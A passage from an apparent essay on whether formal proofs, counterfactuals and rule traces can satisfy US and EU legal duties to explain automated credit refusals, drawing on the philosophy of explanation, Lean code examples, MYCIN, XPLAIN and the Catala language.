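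A proof attached to plain reasons should be lawful if the letter would have satisfied the law without it. The word "mere" suggests that the court objected to a formula sent on its own. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal commentary, paraphrases the paragraph with "merely" applying to the step-by-step description as well. The Advocate General said explicitly that a company may volunteer technical detail, including its algorithms, if it also provides information that lets the person understand the process and the outcome. The court neither repeated nor contradicted this. However, a lender that put two clear sentences before forty pages of Lean, without telling the reader she could stop after the sentences, would risk failing the requirement to be concise.

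Langenbucher and Bauer think the judgment may have done consumers a disservice. Because the CJEU judged the explanation by whether the consumer herself can follow it, it gave her no right to obtain the formula and have an expert audit it. An attached proof would partly make up for this, since her adviser could see which rules and figures the proof used, but only if the lender chose to attach it.

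### What a different file would have led to

In paragraph 62, the CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call such a statement a counterfactual explanation.

For our applicant, this requires more of the lender than a US notice does. To be approved, she would have needed to lower her debt-to-income ratio to 43% and, because of R2, either use no more than 80% of her card limits or have at least 24 months of credit history. A truthful counterfactual therefore reveals R2, although the engine never tested it, and may spare her a second refusal. It also tends to reveal the thresholds, which a US lender may withhold.

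A letter that would probably satisfy the judgment is short:

> A program refused your application automatically because your debt payments take 47% of your income and our limit is 43%. We would have approved you if your debt payments had been within that limit and you had either used no more than 80% of your card limits (you use 85%) or had a credit history of at least 24 months (yours is 14 months).

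Formal methods are useful for checking the second sentence, because it is about a file that nobody submitted and the log of the original decision is not enough to verify it. A prover can confirm that neither rule applies to the altered file, and it would reveal the error if the letter promised approval for a lower ratio alone.

It would not expose a letter that was true but unhelpful. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that if only the company has access to the model, it can choose the counterfactuals that make its decisions look best, and that outsiders would find this hard to detect. Our lender could mention the 24 months and leave out the cards. Everything in the letter would be provable, but the applicant would wait ten months when paying down a card might have been enough. They propose a neutral body, probably a public one, that can inspect the model and produce standard explanations.

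European law also makes wrong data easier to detect. If the lender counted a loan that our applicant had repaid, a US notice may not reveal the error, but Article 15 lets her request the data itself. The CJEU applies this right to data that a company has generated about a person, such as CK's credit profile, and a calculated ratio is the same kind of data. If she makes the request, she can compare the 47% with her own records.

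### Consumer credit since November 2026

The GDPR right applies only to decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so a lender may try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. This will rarely help with consumer loans once the Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, starts to apply on 20 November 2026. Its Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for human intervention, express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

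She can also obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. According to Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), it must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The GDPR also uses the word "logic", and *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a consumer-law commentary on the CK case, has already connected that judgment to Article 18. A court would probably find a bare proof as inadequate under the directive as under the GDPR, because it would not be comprehensible to a consumer.

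### Whether the AI Act's right already applies

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a third right. It covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment and credit scoring. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final choice, so it should matter most to people such as job applicants whom a recruiter rejected after consulting a model.

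Our applicant would gain little from Article 86 of the AI Act, because it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that in credit scoring the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. The lender's engine may also not be an AI system under the Act, because recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. For Annex III systems, it postponed the main rules on high-risk AI (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. That article is therefore formally in force under the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026.

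The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may have almost nothing to apply to yet, because the postponed sections include most of Article 6, which classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk. An organisation can argue that none of these systems is legally high-risk until December 2027, though a person can reply that Article 86 refers to the Annex III list directly.

The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from then on. This covers any system in use in December 2026. The term "operators" includes the organisations that use the systems. One could still argue that lawmakers never meant to suspend an individual's right to an explanation, because the preamble justifies the grace period mainly by the time that providers,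 the companies that develop the systems, need to prepare. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, also describes the grace period in terms of putting systems on the market. Organisations that use systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Anyone refused now would do better to rely on the GDPR or, for a consumer loan, on the directive. The amended AI Act states that it does not affect the GDPR, apart from two articles on the processing of data. Article 22 of the GDPR may still change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate bill that would let a company automate a contract decision even if a human could have made it.

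### The dispute over technical explanations

Researchers disagree about whether the usual technical methods of explaining a model can satisfy these duties. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is optimistic. It assumes that the properties the law requires of an explanation can be matched to the properties each method supplies. A legal expert sorted the AI Act's provisions by, among other things, whom the explanation addresses and what it explains, and the paper then ranked methods by their potential for compliance. It left out how to present the explanation, on the ground that the law seldom prescribes this. That omission is serious if the method must also satisfy the GDPR, because paragraph 59 shows that an explanation can fail there on presentation alone.

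Górski argues that technical explanations produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the consumer learns nothing she can use. He says people get either too little information, such as a general statement that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as formulas and weights that nobody connects to their situation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and what justifies it. Technical methods address how the model reached its output, but a consumer who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know what justifies it under legal, procedural and social norms. He therefore reads the right to an explanation as including that justification.

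Other researchers share some of his doubts. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco F. Huber found that research meant to connect the law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so. SmarterArticles also reports a mathematical argument from Germany that a person cannot use the most popular explainable AI methods to find out whether the decision about her was wrong.

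Górski asks for more than the CJEU, which required the lender to disclose the principles it actually applied but not to defend them. Article 18(3) of the directive gives him some support. Under it, a lender must assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. Someone who knows only that R2 applied to her cannot judge whether the rule meets that standard.

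However, one of his own examples weakens his case. An applicant might learn from a counterfactual that the lender would have approved her if she were 50 or younger. She can't become younger, but she can argue in court that the lender counted her age against her. A purely technical explanation would have given her grounds for a challenge without justifying the decision.

A proof from written rules does better on his test than a list of weights, because it cites a rule that the lender adopted and can be asked to defend. But the proof shows only that R2 required the refusal, not why the lender chose 24 months. To justify that choice, the lender would need evidence such as default rates.

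### The US and EU tests side by side

A bare proof fails as an explanation in the US because it refers only to the lender's own policy, and in the EU because the person affected cannot follow it.

| | US credit law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any refusal of credit, by a person or a program | GDPR: solely automated decisions with significant effects, including decisive scores. Directive: consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing |
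| How she gets the explanation | In the notice, or on request if the notice says so | Usually on request |
| Content | Specific principal reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| Must it be faithful? | Yes, to the factors actually considered or scored | Yes, to the procedure actually applied |
| Her own figures | The lender may leave them out | She can obtain them on request |
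| What would have changed the result | Not required | Suggested by the CJEU as one sufficient form |
| A proof alone | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| A proof attached to plain reasons | Allowed if the reasons are adequate | Probably allowed on the same condition |

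## Whether deriving a decision explains it

US and EU law both reject a bare proof as a statement of reasons. A defender of proofs can reply that the proof already contains the explanation and the letter only has to put it into words. This is true only if deriving a decision from rules and facts explains it. Philosophers of science debated a closely related claim for decades, and most eventually rejected it.

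### The argument for the proof

1. To explain a decision is to show that it follows from rules and facts.
2. A machine-checked proof shows that a decision follows from rules and facts.
3. Therefore, a machine-checked proof explains the decision.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is true if the formalisation matches the written policy. The dispute is about the first premise, which has some intuitive appeal. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and hears that her debt payments take 47% of her income and that the lender refuses everyone above 43%, she seems to have little left to ask.

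Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the classic account of how deriving an event can explain it. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises, because the glass warms and expands first and the mercury then expands more than the glass. This explanation combines particular conditions (a glass tube, mercury, hot water) with general laws about heat and expansion, and together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model. Hempel later wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, that such an argument lets us understand an event by showing that it "was to be expected".

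The refusal seems to fit the model. The applicant's ratio is a particular condition, R1 is a general statement, and the refusal follows from the two. But Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation, and Lean's kernel checks only one of them:

| Condition | Does the kernel check it? |
|---|---|
| The description of the event follows logically from the premises | Yes |
| The premises include general laws, and the derivation needs them | No |
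| Observation or experiment could in principle test the premises | No |
| The premises are true | No |

Hempel and Oppenheim apply the last condition strictly. They hold that if later evidence refutes a premise, the account was never a correct explanation. So if the lender counted a repaid loan and the applicant's true ratio is 41%, the proof through R1 never explained the lender's refusal by their standard.

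It is also doubtful whether R1 is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Hempel's example of a true generalisation that explains nothing, that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Joining the board would not make anyone bald. R1 is more like a law in that it would apply to any new applicant. But R1 is an instruction, and a program or an employee can fail to follow it. The theorem `Refuse applicant` means only that the applicant meets the lender's definition of someone to refuse. It would hold even if a bug had led the engine to approve her. Deriving that the lender actually refused her requires the further premise that the engine follows R1.

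In one respect, proofs meet the model's standard better than the notices that US law accepts. Hempel and Oppenheim consider it incomplete to say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. A notice that gives only "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason is incomplete in the same way. The derivation through R1 includes the 43% limit, so the applicant could have used it to predict her refusal before she applied.

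### Valid derivations that explain nothing

Hempel and Oppenheim describe their four conditions as necessary for an explanation. The argument that a proof counts as an explanation requires the conditions to be sufficient too. Critics of the model soon found derivations that met all four conditions but explained nothing.

The best-known example of a derivation that doesn't explain its conclusion, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, involves a flagpole and its shadow. One can derive the length of the shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this explains why the shadow is that long. One can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same laws, but this doesn't explain the height, since the shadow is not why the pole is that tall.

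Lending rules can also be used to derive a cause from its effect. Suppose a lender sets each customer's credit limit at four times her monthly income. An income of $2,000 explains a limit of $8,000. The limit and the rule also entail the income, but nobody earns $2,000 because of her credit limit. This mistake is easier to miss with refusals. Suppose the lender sends form 12 only to the people it refuses. A prover that searches our applicant's file could find a copy of form 12 and derive her refusal from it. The proof would be valid and its premises true, but it wouldn't explain the refusal, because the lender sent the form as a result of refusing her. The Lean definition of `Refuse` allows only R1 and R2 as grounds, so it blocks this proof unless somebody adds an assumption about form 12.

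Wesley Salmon's counterexample concerns irrelevant premises. John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills, and no man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is valid and uses the premise about the pills, but Jones would not have become pregnant without them either.

Our lender refuses everyone whose ratio exceeds 43%, so it also refuses every applicant under 30 whose ratio exceeds 43%. A prover could use the narrower statement to derive the refusal of a 26-year-old. A notice based on that derivation would list her age as a reason, and she might sue over age discrimination that never happened. Software can catch this error by deleting the fact about her age and testing whether the refusal still follows from the lender's full policy. If it tested against only the narrower statement, the refusal would no longer follow,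 and her age would wrongly seem to matter.

A third case, from Peter Achinstein, is closest to our applicant's. A man eats a pound of arsenic, enough to kill anyone within 24 hours, but a bus hits and kills him within that time, before the poison can work. In our applicant's case, R2 corresponds to the arsenic and R1 to the bus. Her short history and high card utilisation would have led to a refusal under R2, but the engine had already refused her under R1. Deleting premises does not expose the problem here, because the derivation through R2 contains nothing superfluous.

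### What philosophers added to derivation

The most common reply to these cases is that explanations must identify causes. The shadow does not cause the pole's height, the pills made no difference to Jones, and the bus killed the man before the arsenic could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), Salmon persuaded many philosophers that an explanation need only provide causal information and need not be an argument. Hempel had avoided relying on causation because he thought the concept needed analysis. He held that "the knee knocked over the inkwell by hitting the desk" implies a regularity about knees and inkwells.

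The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that describing a mechanism often involves finding the factors between an input and its effect. In the lender's engine, those factors are the tests it ran. The test of R1 came out true and stopped the engine before it tested R2, so R1 explains the refusal.

We have to look at these intermediate steps because neither factor seems to matter if we ask only whether changing it alone would have changed the result. If the applicant's ratio had been 0.40, the engine would still have refused her under R2. If her card utilisation had been 60%, it would still have refused her under R1. We can distinguish the two factors by holding fixed the fact that the engine never tested R2. A lower ratio would then have led to approval, while lower card utilisation would have changed nothing.

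Philip Kitcher kept the idea that explanations are derivations but required them to unify what we know. On his account, a derivation explains if it belongs to the collection that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. This deals with the first two counterexamples. Once the collection contains R1, the statement about applicants under 30 adds a pattern but no new conclusions. Deriving refusals from form 12 fails for anyone whose letter has not gone out yet. But the best collection would keep both R1 and R2, because each covers applicants the other misses. The derivation through R2 would therefore still count as an explanation. Kitcher wanted to describe how a whole body of knowledge explains, whereas the applicant is asking about one event.

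People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) argues that a good answer cites a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the other case. Suppose our applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour, who has a ratio of 0.35, a 14-month credit history and a card utilisation of 60%. Her ratio is a good answer, but her credit history is not, because his is just as short. If she asks why the lender refused her rather than offering a smaller loan, neither rule helps, and somebody would have to tell her whether the lender offers smaller loans.

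The comments on Regulation B describe two methods for selecting the reasons to give an applicant whom a scoring system has refused. One compares the applicant with those who only just passed and the other with all applicants, so they can select different reasons. A proof of refusal contains no comparison group, so whoever writes the letter has to choose one.

### Why the checker cannot pick out the explanation

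Lean's kernel can't help us pick out the derivation that explains a refusal. It accepts both of our derivations and, under the rule of proof irrelevance, treats them as equal. The rule is useful because it lets a compiler erase proofs from finished programs, as a contributor to Lean's forum explains (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). It also lets mathematicians show that two numbers are equal without comparing the proofs attached to them.

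Lean also enforces the rule by generally preventing programs from inspecting a proof to decide which data to return. So no Lean function can take a proof of `Refuse applicant` and return the name of the decision rule that the proof used, because it would have to give different answers for two equal inputs. In an earlier discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020), Brandon Brown regretted that the type theory doesn't distinguish between different proofs of a proposition, though a person can appreciate the differences. Chris Hughes replied that proof irrelevance is optional, because one can use `Type` instead of `Prop`.

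The lender could follow this advice and store the ground for a refusal as data:

```lean
inductive Ground (a : Applicant) : Type where
  | r1 : a.dti > 43 → Ground a
  | r2 : a.history < 24 → a.utilisation > 80 → Ground a

def Ground.reason {a : Applicant} : Ground a → String
  | .r1 _   => "debt-to-income ratio"
  | .r2 _ _ => "credit history and card utilisation"

def g1 : Ground applicant := .r1 (by decide)
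def g2 : Ground applicant := .r2 (by decide) (by decide)

example : g1 ≠ g2 := by simp [g1, g2]
```

The only important change from the definition of `Refuse` is that `Type` replaces `Prop`. The last line now proves that the two grounds are different, and `Ground.reason` turns each into words for a notice. Independent checkers also enforce this distinction. Lean's *Test "tutorial/105_proofIrrelevanceBad"* gives them a file that wrongly treats two elements of a `Type` as automatically equal, which they should reject.

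However, the kernel accepts both `g1` and `g2`. Each value shows which rule somebody used to construct it, but not which rule the engine applied. A compliance team could construct `g2` a week after the refusal.

### Proofs that show why a theorem is true

Mathematicians also distinguish proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that only establish it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". The ancient commentator Proclus used the distinction to criticize Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Euclid extended one side of the triangle and used the exterior angle this creates. Proclus objected that the angles would have the same sum if nobody had extended the side. He regarded the exterior angle as only a sign of the result, much as form 12 is only a sign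 of a refusal.

The modern debate began in 1978, when Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof relies on a property that characterises the object in question, so that varying the property produces a family of related theorems. The derivation through R1 does well on a loose version of this test. Replacing 0.47 with any ratio above 0.43 gives another refusal, and at 0.43 the derivation fails. But the derivation through R2 does equally well. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected that whether a proof explains depends on the context, and Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found an explanatory proof in real analysis that did not fit Steiner's theory. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* reports that the theory is no longer popular, although most later work has still focused on proofs.

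Marc Lange doubts that explanatory proofs share a single pattern. One of his examples is the theorem that if a polynomial has only real coefficients, its non-real roots come in pairs. The roots of x² − 2x + 5, for instance, are 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i. Algebraic manipulation can prove the theorem, but on Lange's account it does not show why the theorem is true. The reason is that the axioms of complex arithmetic stay the same if i is replaced with −i everywhere, so if a + bi is a root of a polynomial with real coefficients, a − bi is also a root.

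Lange has also argued that proofs by induction do not explain the theorems they prove. Such a proof usually starts from 1 and moves upwards, but it can also start from 5 and move in both directions. If both versions explained the theorem, the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5 and vice versa. That would be as odd as a pole and its shadow explaining each other. Alan Baker denies that the two versions are equally explanatory.

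Some philosophers have proposed criteria that a program might be able to apply to formal proofs. Isaac Wilhelm, for example, looks for a balance between a formal proof's simplicity and its depth. A lender should not select its reasons this way, because the derivation through R1 would still be simpler than the one through R2 if the engine had tested R2 first and refused the applicant under that rule.

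Computer proofs also raise a problem of length. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof needed a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment. His worry was about whether we know the theorem is true, and Georges Gonthier largely answered it in 2005 with a proof that the proof assistant Coq checked in full. But Gonthier's proof also works through a huge number of cases, and they teach a reader little about why four colours are enough.

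Mathematicians drew the same distinction in a public dispute about AI. In September 2026, after AI systems had solved major open problems, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Gowers (2026) replied in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that some mathematicians mainly want to understand, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means. He and the signatories disagree about which goal comes first, but they all accept that solving a problem is different from understanding the solution.

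Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind was less worried about opaque proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he wrote that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw. It is more of a problem for someone who has been turned down for a loan, since she usually has only a letter and no experts to help her interpret a proof.

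### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

The argument for the proof looks better than it is because "explain" can also mean "justify". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who explain a decision are often justifying it, and that theories of scientific explanation were never meant to cover this use of the word. Explaining a refusal in the scientific sense means identifying what led to it, while justifying it means showing that it was right by some standard, such as the lender's policy.

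Suppose an underwriter turns our applicant down because he dislikes her neighbourhood, without looking at her finances. The proof through R1 is valid and shows that the policy required a refusal, but it doesn't explain why he refused her. Conversely, if a bug makes the engine read a missing card utilisation figure as 100%, the bug may explain a refusal under R2 but doesn't justify it.

The philosopher William Dray held that historians explain an action by showing that it was the reasonable thing to do. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel objected that this shows only that the person had good reason to act. To explain the action, one must add that the person was in fact disposed to act on such reasons. Similarly, a proof that a decision follows from the lender's policy explains the decision only if whoever made it was disposed to act on that policy, and the underwriter was not.

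The laws on giving reasons mainly require an explanation, since under both US and EU law the lender must give what it actually considered or applied. If any valid justification were enough, the duty would do little against discrimination, because the underwriter could run a prover on the file after deciding and send the applicant the proof through R1.

But someone who contests a refusal also needs to know whether it was justified. In the repaid loan example, a wrong figure led to the refusal. Once the lender corrects the ratio to 41%, R1 no longer applies, but R2 still requires a refusal, even though the applicant might reasonably expect to get her loan. The most useful reply would tell her that the lender refused her because of an incorrect ratio, and separately that its policy would still lead to a refusal because of her credit history and her cards. A prover is well suited to the second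 statement, but it can justify the result only by the lender's policy, which she may also want to challenge.

### When the derivation is also the cause

The first premise of the argument for the proof is too broad, but the counterexamples don't refute a narrower premise, that a derivation explains a decision if the system made the decision by carrying out that derivation. If a lender decides entirely by explicit rules, its engine carries out such a derivation. It loads 0.47, compares it with 0.43, determines that R1 applies and refuses. Each step of the derivation through R1 describes an event in the computer, and each event led to the next, so the derivation is a causal explanation as well as a logical one. It goes from cause to effect, uses no irrelevant facts, and excludes R2 because the engine never tested it.

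This limits what a proof can explain, because the engine's run causes the decision, not the proof. In Lean, the compiler erases proofs of propositions before a program runs, so a proof of `Refuse applicant` cannot be what made the compiled engine refuse her. But the compiler does not erase the choice between `r1` and `r2` in a value of type `Ground`. A lender could write its engine so that every refusal carries such a value, created by the same test that triggers the refusal. The notice could then take its reason from the refusal itself, without anyone having to search for a derivation afterwards.

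The narrower premise also affects how the lender should word its reasons. The engine compared 0.43 with a number in the applicant's file, whether or not that number was correct. If her true ratio is 41%, "your debt payments take 47% of your income" is false and so cannot explain the refusal. The lender should instead write "our records show that your debt payments take 47% of your income", which is true and shows her where to look for the mistake.

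A learned model's decision can also be derived, if every multiplication and addition counts as a step. Someone could formalise that arithmetic and prove that it ends in a refusal, and each step would describe a real cause. The applicant would learn almost nothing from the proof, because no intermediate step corresponds to a reason that she or the lender would recognise. R1 explains her refusal better because the lender wrote it in terms of debt and income, which she can check and try to change.

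## What a rule trace records and what it takes for granted

A lender whose software derives its decisions from rules can explain a refusal by recording the derivation as it runs. This record, called a rule trace, lists which rules the program applied, to which data and in what order. Programmers have generated explanations from traces since the 1970s, and by 1983 they knew fairly precisely what such explanations leave out.

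### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules with conclusions about the organism's identity and tried to establish their conditions. Each condition became a new goal, until the program needed information that only the physician could supply and prompted the physician to enter it.

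*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the history tree, the record that MYCIN kept. Each node records a goal and how the program pursued it. For every rule the program tried, the tree also shows whether the rule succeeded and, if not, why. In one example, Rule 009, which would have identified the organism as Neisseria, failed at its first condition, and Rule 003 succeeded.

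A physician could type WHY to move up this tree and HOW to move down it. In a sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. The printout says that MYCIN has already established three properties of the organism, and that if the patient caught the infection elsewhere, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up the next goal, identifying the organism. The physician then asks HOW MYCIN established one of the three properties, and it cites Rule 027. When the physician asks about another property, the result of a laboratory stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

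MYCIN produced its English explanations from templates. Its rules used only 60 basic functions, each with a fill-in-the-blank phrase. A new rule built from these functions needed no explanatory text of its own, and changing a rule automatically changed its explanation.

Unlike our lender's log, MYCIN's record included the rules that failed, so a user could ask why the program had not reached a conclusion and learn what had blocked the rules that would have led to it. A refused applicant usually wants to know this about approval. MYCIN's record also went back to what the user had typed. The lender's log starts with `dti=0.47`, which another program calculated from the applicant's debts and income. If the log included that calculation, she could ask how the lender got 0.47 and find the repaid loan among her debts.

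### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. Clancey (1983) reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the explanations helped students surprisingly little. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to anyone under 8, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule doesn't include this reason, so MYCIN could print the rule for a student but couldn't explain why it was there.

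Clancey's 1983 article gives the age in this rule as 8, but when he recalled the same puzzle in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (1993), he gave it as 7. Nobody could tell from the rule alone which age is right, but someone who knows the rule protects developing teeth can look up when they finish forming. That person can also judge when to break the rule, for instance if the infection is likely to kill the child and no other drug will work.

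Some rules need little explanation. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, and Clancey thought it enough to say that such a rule states a fact about the world. Rules that depend on a causal process need much more explanation, and there is no natural place to stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey observed that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as not wanting black teeth.

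A familiar explanation can still be false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat glucose". Research had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember the rule. A lender could easily give an applicant a similar explanation, such as "people with short credit histories are less careful with money". The applicant would understand it immediately, but it might have nothing to do with why the lender adopted R2.

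MYCIN also couldn't explain the order in which it worked. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had entered them. If a physician had asked why it considered one possibility before another, the correct answer would have been that somebody had entered that rule first. The same problem is more serious in our lender's engine, because the reason in the applicant's notice may depend on which rule somebody entered first.

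Clancey's study of the rules also bears on how to choose principal reasons from a long derivation. Many conditions in MYCIN's rules set the context or screened out pointless questions rather than providing evidence. For example, one rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism. Clancey wrote a program that removed such conditions from 40 rules about bacterial meningitis before explaining the rules. Removing these conditions left only one other condition in the vast majority of MYCIN's rules. Where more remained, he could always pick out one as the "key factor", the piece of evidence the rule was about. A credit policy with thirty conditions may well shrink in the same way, since "the applicant is an adult" and "the application is complete" are not reasons for refusing anyone. But MYCIN's rules did not label their conditions, so someone who understood the subject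 had to add the labels first.

### XPLAIN and the recipe without reasons

William Swartout ran into the same difficulty with a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, sorts their questions into three types. Some were about how the program calculated something. Others were about why its advice made sense, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The rest came from confusion about its terms. One subject, asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, did not know how to answer because the function was abnormal but not changing.

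The old program could translate its code and its trace into English, which dealt with the first type. The English was hard to follow. After finding that a patient had an underactive thyroid, the program reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of these steps were bookkeeping, and none made it clear that the program was about to lower the dose. The program also couldn't give a medical reason for doing so. Swartout compared it to a cook following a recipe. The cake turns out well and the cook can list every step, but only the person who wrote the recipe knows what the baking powder is for.

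His remedy was to have a second program write the first one and keep notes. XPLAIN started from two bodies of knowledge:

- The domain model held facts about causes. Too little potassium makes the heart more likely to develop a dangerous rhythm, for example, and so does digitalis.
- The domain principles held general methods. One of them was to look for anything that adds to a drug's dangerous effects and, if the patient has it, to give less of the drug.

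XPLAIN matched the principle against the facts, found that low potassium and high calcium both qualified, wrote code to check for each, and saved every step. When a physician later asked why the program requested the patient's potassium level, it could explain that low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous rhythm more likely, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

Swartout also considered the easier solution of storing a prepared sentence beside each piece of code. He objected that a programmer can change the code without changing the sentence, which may then no longer describe what the code does. Lenders run this risk whenever they use a template to turn an internal code such as R1 into "debt-to-income ratio". If someone rewrites R1 to test total debt and leaves the template alone, every later notice under R1 will be wrong.

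For our lender, XPLAIN's domain model could include the fact that heavy debt payments make missed payments more likely, and a principle could turn that fact into a rule like R1. But the developer had to supply any numerical weights, so XPLAIN could explain why the lender looks at debt but not why the limit is 43% rather than 45%. An applicant at 44% would care mostly about the limit. XPLAIN also took its facts as given. Ten years later, Clancey no longer thought that a recorded reason shows a rule to be correct. A recorded reason helps people understand why somebody wrote the rule and improve it.

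### Trace, justification and strategy

The work on MYCIN and XPLAIN separates three answers to the question "why?":

| Answer | What it gives | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The rules the program applied, and the data it applied them to | R1 applied, because 0.47 is more than 0.43 |
| Justification | The reason for having the rule | Evidence, if the lender has any, that borrowers above 43% default too often |
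| Strategy | The reason the program took its steps in that order, and stopped where it did | R1 comes first in the file, and the engine stops at the first match |

Justification here concerns the rule, not the refusal of one applicant, and it takes knowledge that neither a trace nor a proof contains.

US and EU law mostly require the trace, but people who use these systems seem to want more. In a 1995 experiment by Ye and Johnson, justifications did more than traces to persuade auditors to accept a program's advice.

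### Legislation as a program

Traces should work best where a public body calculates a tax or a benefit from legislation. The rules are public, many are already close to arithmetic, and the agency did not invent them. If someone asks why the income limit is what it is, the agency can point to the article that Parliament passed. Anyone who still thinks the limit is unfair may have to take that up with Parliament.

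Catala is a programming language for this kind of law. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed it so that lawyers and programmers could read and edit the same document. The programmer places each piece of code directly under the article it implements. The language also follows the way statutes are usually written, with a general rule first and exceptions after it, often many pages later.

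One of their test cases was section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their main home may exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income, and many couples who file jointly may exclude up to $500,000. In simplified form, the Catala code looks like this:

```catala
scope HomeSale:
  definition gain_cap equals $250,000

scope HomeSale:
  exception definition gain_cap
    under condition joint_return and both_lived_there
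    consequence equals $500,000
```

If the couple meets the condition, the second definition replaces the first. If two exceptions apply and the law does not rank them, the program stops with an error instead of choosing one. The order of the definitions in the file does not affect the result, so Catala avoids the problems with rule order that troubled Clancey, and there is less strategy to explain in a trace.

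For a couple with a gain of $400,000, a trace could look like this:

```
gain               $400,000   (input)
joint_return       true       (input)
both_lived_there   true       (input)
gain_cap           $500,000   section 121(b)(2), exception to 121(b)(1)
taxable_gain       $0
```

The reference to the subsection is very useful to a taxpayer because she can look it up and argue that the agency misread it, but our refused applicant cannot look up R1.

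The Catala team has also worked on turning such traces into explanations for individuals. CatalaLang's *catala-explain* is a software module for this purpose, but in May 2026 a public index of the project listed its last code change as January 2024. In 2024 Merigoux and four colleagues published a report for Inria, the French computing research institute, on moving from transparency to automated explanation. Its title lists computational, legal and organisational obstacles.

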